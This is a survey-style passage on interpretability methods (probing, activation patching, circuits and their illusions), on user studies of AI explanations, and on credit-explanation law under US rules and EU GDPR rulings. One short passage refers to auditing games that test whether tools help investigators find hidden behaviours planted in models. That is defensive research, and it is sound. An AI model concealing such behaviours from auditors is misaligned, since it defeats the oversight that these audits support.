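Much of the disagreement was about whether an explanation has to be faithful or only plausible. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want a faithful score for each word should use saliency methods, which are designed for that purpose. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as a source of hypotheses that researchers then have to confirm by ablating heads (switching them off). The original experiments used networks with one attention layer, so their numbers do not carry over to transformers, but the likely cause of the results does, because every layer of a transformer mixes information between words.

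### Removing a property from BERT's activations

Probing also left open whether a network uses the information that a probe can find in it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested this by deleting a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's activations and checking whether BERT still predicted the right words. They trained a linear probe for the property and removed every direction that the probe relied on. They then trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated the process until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.

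Deleting any directions might do damage, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows results for BERT's last layer, which has 768 directions. BERT could see the word it had to predict in this test, so its accuracy was about 94% before any deletion.

| Property | Probe's accuracy (always guessing the most common label) | Directions removed | Words right after removing the property | Words right after removing random directions |
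|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe could easily find where phrases start and end, but BERT predicted words slightly better when this information was removed. It may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them in the last one. Parts of speech clearly mattered for its predictions. The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks, because removing any 738 of the 768 directions destroys nearly all the information.

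Across the six properties, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much the property mattered. Six is a small sample for a correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries alone shows that BERT does not necessarily use everything a probe can find.

Elazar and colleagues hid a word from BERT, as in its training, and had the model predict it. When they removed information about 12 parts of speech from the model's internal states, accuracy fell from 57% to 33%. The loss was concentrated in small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" instead of "and", "of" and "a".

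They also removed properties from earlier layers, which bears on the claim by Tenney and colleagues that BERT handles parts of speech early. When the word was visible, a probe could read its part of speech at every layer, but removing that information did the most harm at layer 11 of 12. When the word was hidden, removing the information did the most harm around layer 3 and at layer 12. The layer where a probe finds a property is therefore a poor guide to where the network depends on it. The method removes only what a linear probe can find, and later layers sometimes recovered a deleted property.

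### Activation patching on one pair of sentences

Amnesic probing removes a property from a whole layer. To find which neurons or attention heads carry it, Vig and colleagues borrowed causal mediation analysis from medical statistics. A drug may give patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for them may also affect their illness. Mediation analysis separates the part of the drug's effect that passes through the aspirin from the rest, and in a network a neuron or attention head takes the place of the aspirin.

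Their example was gender bias in GPT-2:

1. Run the model on "The nurse said that". It gives "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14.
2. Run it on "The man said that", and store its activations. The probabilities are now 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1.
3. Run it on "The nurse said that" again, but overwrite one neuron's activation at "nurse" with the stored activation from "man". Let the later layers continue from there.
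4. Calculate the ratio again.

The total effect of changing the word is 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93. If the overwritten neuron raises the ratio from 0.14 to 0.28, its indirect effect is 0.28/0.14 − 1 = 1, about 1% of the total. Researchers now call this procedure activation patching and also use it on attention heads and whole layers. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes a version that replaces only one direction in a component's activations.

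To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she" and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". They replaced "she" with "he" and patched the attention weights. In the small version of GPT-2, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all of them, and the first six they selected were in layers 4 and 5. In an untrained copy of the network, the effect was not concentrated in a few heads. A year earlier, Vig had linked one of the most influential heads to pronouns just by looking at its attention patterns, so in this case inspecting the patterns had led to the right hypothesis.

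Atticus Geiger and colleagues used the same copying step to test a complete hypothesis about how a network computes its answer. For example, XOR is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network might compute it by first evaluating two statements, "at least one input is 1" and "the inputs are not both 1", and then checking whether both are true. For the inputs (1, 1), the second statement is false, so the answer is 0. If some neurons store whether the second statement is true, copying their activations from a run on (0, 0), where it is true, should change the answer to 1. This swap is called an interchange intervention. Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the hypothesis predicts.

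*Causal Abstraction* (2023) develops the theory behind this and offers it as a common language for mechanistic interpretability, partly to discourage "just-so" stories unrelated to a model's internal workings. The paper compares a network to the weather, in which huge numbers of small variables can follow simpler patterns on a larger scale.

### Gradients as a shortcut for patching

Patching requires a separate run for every component, which is slow for a model with millions of neurons. A shortcut that Neel Nanda proposed, attribution patching, estimates all the effects at once:

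effect of patching ≈ (a_man − a_nurse) × ∂y/∂a

Here a is an activation, y is the output being measured, and the gradient comes from the run on "nurse". The researcher needs only two ordinary runs and one backward pass per sentence pair. In the small GPT-2, patching the attention heads alone would take 144 runs per pair.

The formula has the same form as gradient times input, with an activation in place of a pixel and the other sentence as the baseline. Olah had wanted to set his work apart from saliency maps, but this shortcut brought their mathematics and its problems into that work. Where the output has saturated, the gradient is 0 and the shortcut gives an estimated effect of 0, even if patching would change the output a great deal. Later researchers fixed this by averaging the gradient over the path between the two activations, as Integrated Gradients does. Researchers can at least test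 the shortcut's estimates exactly, by using it to find promising components and then patching those.

### A circuit for indirect objects

The best-known result of these methods is a circuit in GPT-2 small that Kevin Wang and colleagues described in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2023). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". They traced this prediction to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven groups. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others use this to steer attention away from "John", and a last group, the name movers, copies the remaining name.

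To test the circuit, they replaced the activations of all other heads with averages. The circuit alone kept 87% of the model's preference for the correct name over the wrong one. They expected the behaviour to break down when they switched off the name movers, but the preference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had contributed little before took over.

This is much better evidence than a saliency map or a probe can give, because it includes predictions about what happens when parts of the network change. However, it covers only one small model and sentences built from a few templates. The backup heads also show that ablation in general can mislead, since a component that matters a great deal in normal use can appear unimportant when a researcher removes it.

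### Patching illusions and rival circuits

Patching can also make an unused direction look important. Suppose a component has two activations. The first is 1 for "man" and −1 for "nurse", but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both words, but would make the network output "he" if it were 1. Patching the whole component from "man" into "nurse" changes (−1, 0) to (1, 0), which has no effect on the output. Patching only the diagonal direction between the two activations changes (−1, 0) to (0, 1), and the network outputs "he". The experiment appears to have found where the network stores gender, but it has only activated a pathway that the network never uses for these words.

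*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion and finds it in the indirect-object task too. In 2024 a group that included Geiger replied that sensible explanations can also meet the paper's definition of an illusion, and attributed the cases found in practice to how the paper's experiments were set up. Patching the whole component as well is an easy precaution, since it exposes the illusion in the example above.

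A more general problem is that several explanations can pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could check every candidate explanation. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR perfectly. They searched it in two ways:

- **Circuit first.** They looked for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, and then for logical steps that fit the neurons in each part. Many parts worked perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.
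- **Algorithm first.** They wrote down two different ways to compute XOR and searched for neurons that matched each one under interchange interventions. Both matched perfectly, each in several places.

Nobody can run such an exhaustive search on a large model, so the number of alternatives to the indirect-object circuit is unknown. Larger networks have room for more alternatives, and the backup heads show that GPT-2 has at least some redundancy.

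In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved a still more damaging result about interchange interventions. Researchers rarely find a variable stored in just a few neurons, so they first translate the activations into new coordinates, usually with a linear translation, and swap values there. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible translation is allowed, any network can be made to match any algorithm perfectly, under fairly weak assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that some activation can produce each possible output. A flexible enough translation can identify the input, compute the algorithm's answer itself and pick an activation that makes the network give that answer.

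In practice, their translations reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task in language models with random weights and in trained models too small to solve the task. The dispute over large probes raises the same problem, since a powerful enough tool can do the work that researchers credit to the network. As with probes, trained and untrained networks still differed, because simpler translations were enough as training progressed.

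Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, but the conclusions then depend on the assumption that networks store information linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that networks do not always do this, and they see no principled way to decide how complex a translation to allow.

Researchers have begun to respond to these results by setting more modest goals than finding the one true mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why rival explanations remain possible. The data may fit many explanations, as with probes and saliency maps, in which case researchers can reduce the number by allowing only simple ones. Or the network itself may have redundant pathways, in which case only more targeted interventions will help. The paper proposes treating an explanation as a simplified model that answers a stated set of questions about the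 network. Barez and colleagues likewise point to calls for reproducible, falsifiable claims.

Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that an explanation need only help people predict or control a network. On that view, two incompatible circuits for XOR can both be acceptable to someone who wants to predict the network's answers. But an engineer who plans to remove some of the network's neurons needs a circuit that also predicts the effect of removing them.

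## Experiments on whether explanations help people

Méloux and colleagues consider a modest view in which an explanation need only help people predict or control a model. Researchers can test whether an explanation does this by giving some participants the model's output with the explanation and others the output alone. Few papers on explainable AI report such an experiment.

### How few papers test with people

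In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) counted how many papers test their explanations on people. They searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a database of research papers, for terms such as "explainable AI" and "interpretable machine learning", and found 18,254 papers. Only 253 of these also had a phrase such as "human evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers read those 253, set 16 aside as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, had tested an explanation on people.

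The true share is almost certainly higher. The list of phrases leaves out "user study", a common name for this kind of experiment, and nobody read the 18,001 papers that the filter removed. The filter would have missed one of the best-known experiments, by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, because the abstract mentions only "user studies". Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would leave the figure at 7%. They also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences, which found that one in five had tested with users.

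Many of the 128 tests were weak. Thirteen papers did not report how many people took part, several relied on two or three experts, and some simply asked participants whether they found the system explainable.

### What the experiments measure

The researchers who do test with people measure different things, and an explanation can do well on one measure and badly on another:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | Why a good result may not be enough |
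|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Participants rate the explanation | People may like explanations that do not help them |
| Trust | Participants rate their confidence in the model, or researchers record how closely they follow its advice | People may follow wrong advice as readily as right advice |
| Simulatability | Participants predict the model's output for a new input | A person can predict an output without noticing that it is wrong |
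| Error detection | Researchers check whether participants correct the model's mistakes | A person who rejects all advice also rejects every mistake |
| Joint accuracy | Researchers compare people who have the AI's help with people alone and the AI alone | The gain may come from the AI's advice, not from the explanation |

Over-reliance is following an AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. An explanation that made people trust the AI more would reduce under-reliance but increase over-reliance. Ideally, an explanation would help people tell good advice from bad.

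### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested simulatability with 32 students who had taken at least one computer science or statistics course. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The researchers tried five kinds of explanation, including LIME and "prototypes", which explain a prediction by showing a similar example.

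In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations and repeated the predictions. The model was wrong on half of the inputs, so students could not succeed by working out the right answer themselves. In the counterfactual test, students saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted what the model would do after a few words or values changed. They did this first without explanations and then with them.

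Without explanations, students predicted the model's output correctly about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised the score on incomes by 11 percentage points, and prototypes raised the score on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points. None of the other 18 comparisons showed a reliable change. With 20 comparisons, about one should look significant by chance, so the two successes are modest evidence. The margins of error were roughly 8 to 13 points either way, so the study could easily have missed a useful effect.

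In one failure, the model had labelled a review positive, and the students had to predict its label after "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". The label changed to negative, but LIME had given these words tiny weights, so nothing in its explanation suggested the change.

The students also rated how well each explanation showed the model's reasons. Their ratings did not predict whether they would get the next answer right. An explanation that combined several methods had some of the highest ratings but no clear benefit. Other experiments have had similar results. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) cites one in which highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about it.

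In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran a much larger test on images, with 1,150 people recruited online. In each of three rounds, participants studied five pictures with the classifier's predictions, then predicted its output for seven new pictures without help. Some participants also saw saliency maps for the pictures they studied. Others saw only the predictions, or the predictions with a map of eye-catching regions made without using the classifier.

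Each of the three tasks used a different classifier. One told huskies from wolves by the background (snow or grass). Another identified two plant families from leaves that untrained people cannot easily tell apart. The third, a standard classifier, often confused red foxes with kit foxes. The table shows participants' accuracy over the three rounds divided by that of people without maps, so 1 means no benefit. Bold marks statistically significant gains.

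| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion (hide a region and measure the change) | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

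Grad-CAM's coarse maps did best on the task where participants only had to notice that the classifier used the background. No map helped on the fox task. Colin and colleagues think this is because a map shows which part of an image the classifier uses but not what it detects there. Learning that it uses the ears, for example, does not tell a participant whether pointed or round ears count toward a class. They also found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. That evidence is a correlation across only three tasks, but their explanation accounts for the failure better than the alternatives they tried.

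One of those alternatives was that the maps for the foxes were less faithful. Colin and colleagues found that faithfulness scores did not predict which maps helped people, and if anything, maps with higher scores helped less. However, they measured faithfulness by deleting pixels, and Hooker and colleagues had found that this test does not separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar images. The result is therefore better evidence that the score is flawed than that faithfulness doesn't matter.

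### Catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, used a model simple enough to need no post-hoc explanation. It priced New York apartments by a weighted sum of either two features (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the price. The two-feature and eight-feature versions gave the same price for all but one apartment, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

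"Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability" reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in total. In the first, 1,250 people priced twelve apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own price. A control group priced the apartments without a model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. They also reported more confidence in it than people who used the eight-feature model with its weights hidden, but they followed it no more closely. Following it more closely would have made their estimates more accurate, since the model priced ordinary apartments better than they did.

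The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its predicted price was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights had the information to spot the problem, but they corrected the price less than participants who could not. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

This probably happened because the weights distracted people from the apartment's odd features. In the third experiment, participants priced every apartment before they saw the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than participants who saw them in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual almost removed the difference. The weights described the model completely and exactly, so a more faithful explanation would not have solved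 the problem.

### Accuracy of people and AI together

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked at earlier experiments in which explanations had improved people's decisions. In all of them, the AI alone was more accurate than people who had its help. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake were right 51% of the time by themselves and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

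Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer and book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school entrance test, and paid them more for accuracy. On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the AI highlighted were right 88% of the time.

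No explanation did significantly better than the confidence figure on any task, even when a researcher prepared it by hand. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. On the beer reviews and logic questions, highlighting or justifying the AI's answer helped when the answer was right and hurt when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out. Participants still liked some explanations. In one version of the beer review task, a researcher highlighted phrases for the AI's answer, or for both possible answers if the AI was unsure. With these highlights, 70% of participants found the AI's help useful, compared with 57% with only the confidence figure.

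*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse by 0.23 than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. Showing the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference to either comparison. The researchers suggested that the field pay less attention to explanations and confidence and more to how people and AI divide the work.

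The result did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people who need the most help judging an AI's advice are also the least able to evaluate its explanations.

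The AI systems in these experiments were mostly classifiers, much weaker than current models. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. From 1,955 results in 420 papers, they again found that people did better with AI than alone, by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and in those, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone, by 0.35.

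This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). This is the broadest evidence so far on explanations from language models, but it does not show that the explanations caused the gains. The researchers did not randomly assign explanations across studies, and they tested many other factors without correcting for the number of tests. Over-reliance could also produce such gains, because when an AI is better than its users, anything that makes them accept more of its answers will raise their accuracy. The paper reports the association only for gains over people working alone, so it does not show whether people became better at judging the AI.

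### Replies from the defenders of explanations

Explanations did not help even on the hard logic questions, which people alone got right about two-thirds of the time. Defenders can still argue that researchers chose poor tasks. Anyone can judge a beer review, so highlighted words add little, and Turek's summary of the DARPA programme reported that explanations helped only when a task was hard enough. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that laboratory tasks may not resemble real uses of AI.

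To check whether the highlighted words in a review justify an AI's answer, a person has to read the review, which is most of the work of judging it. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) describes an account by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people weigh the effort of engaging with an explanation against its benefit. On this account, relying too much on the AI can be a reasonable way to save effort, and explanations should help only where checking them is much easier than making the decision.

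Other researchers have tried to make people think before they accept an AI's answer. In a study by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), participants either decided before seeing the AI's advice, saw it only if they asked, or had to wait for it. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, notes that these designs slightly reduced over-reliance but made no significant difference to performance, and that participants liked them least. Such designs can also make people rely too little on the AI. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, cite studies in which radiologists who judged an X-ray first made less use of the AI's advice, even though the AI was more accurate.

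### Miller's proposal

Miller thinks it is a mistake for AI systems to recommend an answer at all, because a recommendation fixes a person's attention on one option and the explanation then serves to justify that option. He argues that experienced decision-makers use intuition to narrow the choice to a few options and then look for evidence for and against each.

Miller compares two friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and why. Prudence asks what you are considering and gives you the evidence on both sides. With a tool like Prudence, a doctor who suspects influenza would get the findings for and against it, could do the same for pneumonia, and would then decide. Miller calls this approach "evaluative AI" and recommends it for important, infrequent decisions by people who are accountable for them and have time to explore.

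When he asked an audience of more than 100, only three people preferred Bluster, but this is weak evidence about what they would use. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) notes that weighing evidence takes more mental effort than following a recommendation, so people may prefer the recommendation.

Le and colleagues, who include Miller, tested the idea on people who had to decide whether a house's price was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's answer with the evidence for it, another saw that evidence without the answer, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices. The third group decided more accurately than the other two. It relied less on wrong advice than the first group, but rejected right advice slightly more often.

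Kornowicz got a less encouraging result with 375 people in Germany, who estimated the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The AI was a simple statistical model, and SHAP supplied the evidence for and against. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0), so lower is better. Always answering 50% would score 0.25, and the AI alone scored 0.178.

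| What participants saw | People | Error | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence for and against | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (Miller's design) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in error were not statistically significant, so the ranking may be due to chance, but all three groups with evidence were significantly slower than the two groups without it. In Miller's design, only 57 of the 91 people opened the evidence in every round.

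The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the disagreement. Le and colleagues displayed some of the evidence automatically, while Kornowicz's participants had to click to see it. Le and colleagues had no group without AI, so they could not show that their design beat unaided judgment. Neither study tested the experts Miller had in mind.

### Why safety researchers seldom run these trials

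Safety-motivated researchers rarely run controlled trials with users, and would probably say that users are not their audience. Afroogh and colleagues similarly distinguish attempts to make a model's decisions understandable to users, so that they trust it, from attempts to find out how the model works. Safety researchers need a faithful account of the model, and as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, users' decisions cannot show whether an account is faithful. The apartment experiments support this, since people made poor use of an explanation that was exactly right.

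Safety researchers also read explanations, and they could over-trust the label on a sparse autoencoder's feature just as data scientists over-trusted the tools they used every day. In auditing games, researchers test for this by checking whether investigators find more hidden behaviours with a tool than without it, although the investigators are now often AI agents.

Karvonen and colleagues came closest to repeating Hase and Bansal's test. They used a language model in place of the students and found no gain from the interpretability tools. Replacing people with language models makes such tests much cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these stand-ins can bypass the explanation, so a good score may reflect what the stand-in could already work out from the input.

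## What laws and courts require of an explanation

Since the 1970s, American lenders have had to explain why they refuse credit. Statutes, court rulings and regulators' guidance show that people have wanted explanations mostly to find mistakes and object to decisions.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans American lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and similar characteristics. It also entitles applicants to a statement of specific reasons when a lender refuses a loan, closes an account or worsens its terms. According to a circular from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the main federal regulator, printed in the Federal Register (2022), this requirement is meant to discourage discrimination and help applicants correct errors or improve their credit.

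A lender cannot simply tell applicants that they failed to reach the qualifying score. The CFPB's official commentary on the rules, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the lender's reasons to accurately describe the factors it scored. The lender may not leave out a principal reason, even one that seems unrelated to credit, such as the age of the applicant's car. The rules don't specify how many reasons to give, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

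The commentary accepts two ways of turning a score into reasons. Both compare the applicant's points on each factor with an average, and pick the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below it. The average can come from applicants who only just passed or from all applicants. Suppose a lender adds up points for four factors and requires 100, and an applicant gets 80:

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
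|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 20 | 25 | 5 | 45 | **25** |
| Income | 25 | 35 | **10** | 37 | 12 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 24 | **14** | 25 | **15** |
| Age of car | 25 | 18 | none | 20 | none |
| Total | 80 | 102 | | 127 | |

If the lender gives two reasons, it can lawfully cite length of residence and income, based on a comparison with people who just passed, or payment record and length of residence, based on a comparison with all applicants. Payment record hardly separates this applicant from people who just passed, because they also had poor payment records and made up for them elsewhere. Because the score is a plain sum, a factor's shortfall against the average for all applicants is its Shapley value with the sign reversed. Lenders who use SHAP on complex models are extending an old practice.

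The notice can also be very short. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The applicant does not learn how many more years would have been needed, or whether more years alone would have changed the decision.

### Two withdrawn circulars on complex models

The CFPB's 2022 circular concluded that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons for refusing credit, even when their algorithms are too complex for them to identify those reasons. A lender may not use an algorithm that prevents it from doing so, and failing to understand its own methods is no defence. A footnote adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate their accuracy, which researchers call faithfulness. Such validation may be impossible for less interpretable models.

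The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders may not tick the closest reason on the checklist in the regulator's sample forms if it is not the real one. If an algorithm refuses someone because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be an acceptable reason. If it cuts a credit limit because of where a customer shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender should name the kind of shop. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission alleged that CompuCredit had made similar cuts, partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs.

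The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, when the regulator withdrew 67 documents. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the CFPB said the withdrawal was not necessarily final, but that it should not enforce or rely on the documents in the meantime.

Withdrawing the circulars had less legal effect than it may appear, because they were statements of policy that created no duties of their own. The statute and the commentary still require specific and accurate reasons. The regulator no longer explicitly warns lenders that this requirement rules out models they cannot explain, and it has also withdrawn its warning about post-hoc methods. A court could still reach the same conclusions from the text of the law, and the consumer-law group NCLC (2025) has advised lawyers on how to keep using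 the withdrawn documents in lawsuits.

### The dispute over a European right to explanation

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions of any kind that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. A company may make them only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly consented. Where it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person have a human intervene, give their point of view and contest the decision. Articles 13 to 15 entitle the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

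Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR created a right to explanation, though Afroogh and colleagues write that it enshrined one and made XAI a necessity for companies. The word "explanation" appears in this sense in Recital 71, not in the binding articles. Recital 71 is part of the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but creates no rights by itself.

In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people no right to an explanation of a specific automated decision. They distinguished this from an explanation of how a system works in general. Articles 13 and 14 require companies to provide information about the logic of an automated system when they collect data, before any decision exists, so the information can only be about the system in general. Article 15 uses the same words, and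 they argued that it must mean the same thing.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. They also doubted the distinction between explaining a system and explaining one of its decisions. A machine-learning model usually gives the same output for the same input, so a full account of how it works, together with a person's data, would also explain that person's result.

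### Counterfactual explanations

Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, also proposed a form of explanation that needs no account of a model's inner workings. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to a person's data that would have changed the decision. For a model f, a person's data x and a desired output y′, a computer searches for altered data x′ that minimise

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′), where d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

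The first term penalises outputs far from the desired one, and the search raises λ until the output is close enough. The second term penalises large changes to the data. It divides the change in each feature k by MADₖ, the feature's median absolute deviation, which measures how much the feature typically varies between people. This puts changes in euros and years on a common scale.

Suppose a lender gives 2 points for every €1,000 of yearly income and 4 points for every year at the current address, and requires 100 points for a loan. An applicant with an income of €30,000 and five years at the address gets 60 + 20 = 80. Either €10,000 more income or five more years at the address would supply the missing 20 points. If income typically varies by €10,000 and time at an address by two years, the distances for these changes are 10/10 = 1 and 5/2 = 2.5. The income change is smaller, so the explanation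 is "with an income of €40,000, you would have got the loan".

A counterfactual explanation answers the bank customer's question, which a feature attribution leaves open. It also avoids the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues because it reports the model's output on the changed data. Anyone with access to the model can check it by running the model once on that data.

But several counterfactuals can be true at once, and which one the applicant sees depends on the distance formula. If time at an address typically varied by ten years, the formula would have selected staying five more years. The applicant may be unable to make the suggested change, or the lender may have replaced the model by the time they make it. A single counterfactual also leaves out every factor it does not change.

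### SCHUFA and the gap between scorer and lender

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling of the EU's Court of Justice usually known as the SCHUFA case, concerned a German woman whom a lender had refused a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA for her data and for the removal of entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

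The Court ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Without the Court's ruling, nobody would have had to explain the refusal. SCHUFA would have owed the applicant no explanation because it would not have made a decision, and a bank generally cannot explain a score it did not calculate.

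Whether the ruling applies therefore depends on how a score is used. It is unclear whether it covers a lender that treats the score as one consideration among many.

### Dun & Bradstreet and what a company must disclose

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU decided what a credit-scoring company must tell the people it scores. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. An Austrian court held that the company had not explained her score. It had told her only that it gave certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The information it sent her also indicated that her credit standing was very good, contradicting the assessment.

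A court in Vienna enforcing the decision appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value CK got for each factor, and the ranges of data that receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the answer.

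The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of its result in their case. The company must explain the procedure and principles that it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used and how to contest the decision. This means that:

- Sending a complex formula is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible.
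- The complexity of the calculation does not excuse a company from explaining it.
- A national court may find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.
- A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. A national law that generally refuses access whenever a trade secret is at stake is invalid.

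The Court agreed with Selbst and Powles on the central point. It found the right to an explanation in a binding article and used Recital 71 to interpret that article. The right still covers only decisions that count as automated under Article 22, though the SCHUFA ruling had broadened that category.

The Vienna court had also worried that a company could send a false explanation. The Court of Justice did not make the expert's list of other people's scores a general requirement. When a company invokes secrecy, CK has to rely on an authority or judge to check whether the explanation matches the calculation.

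### The AI Act and its postponed duties

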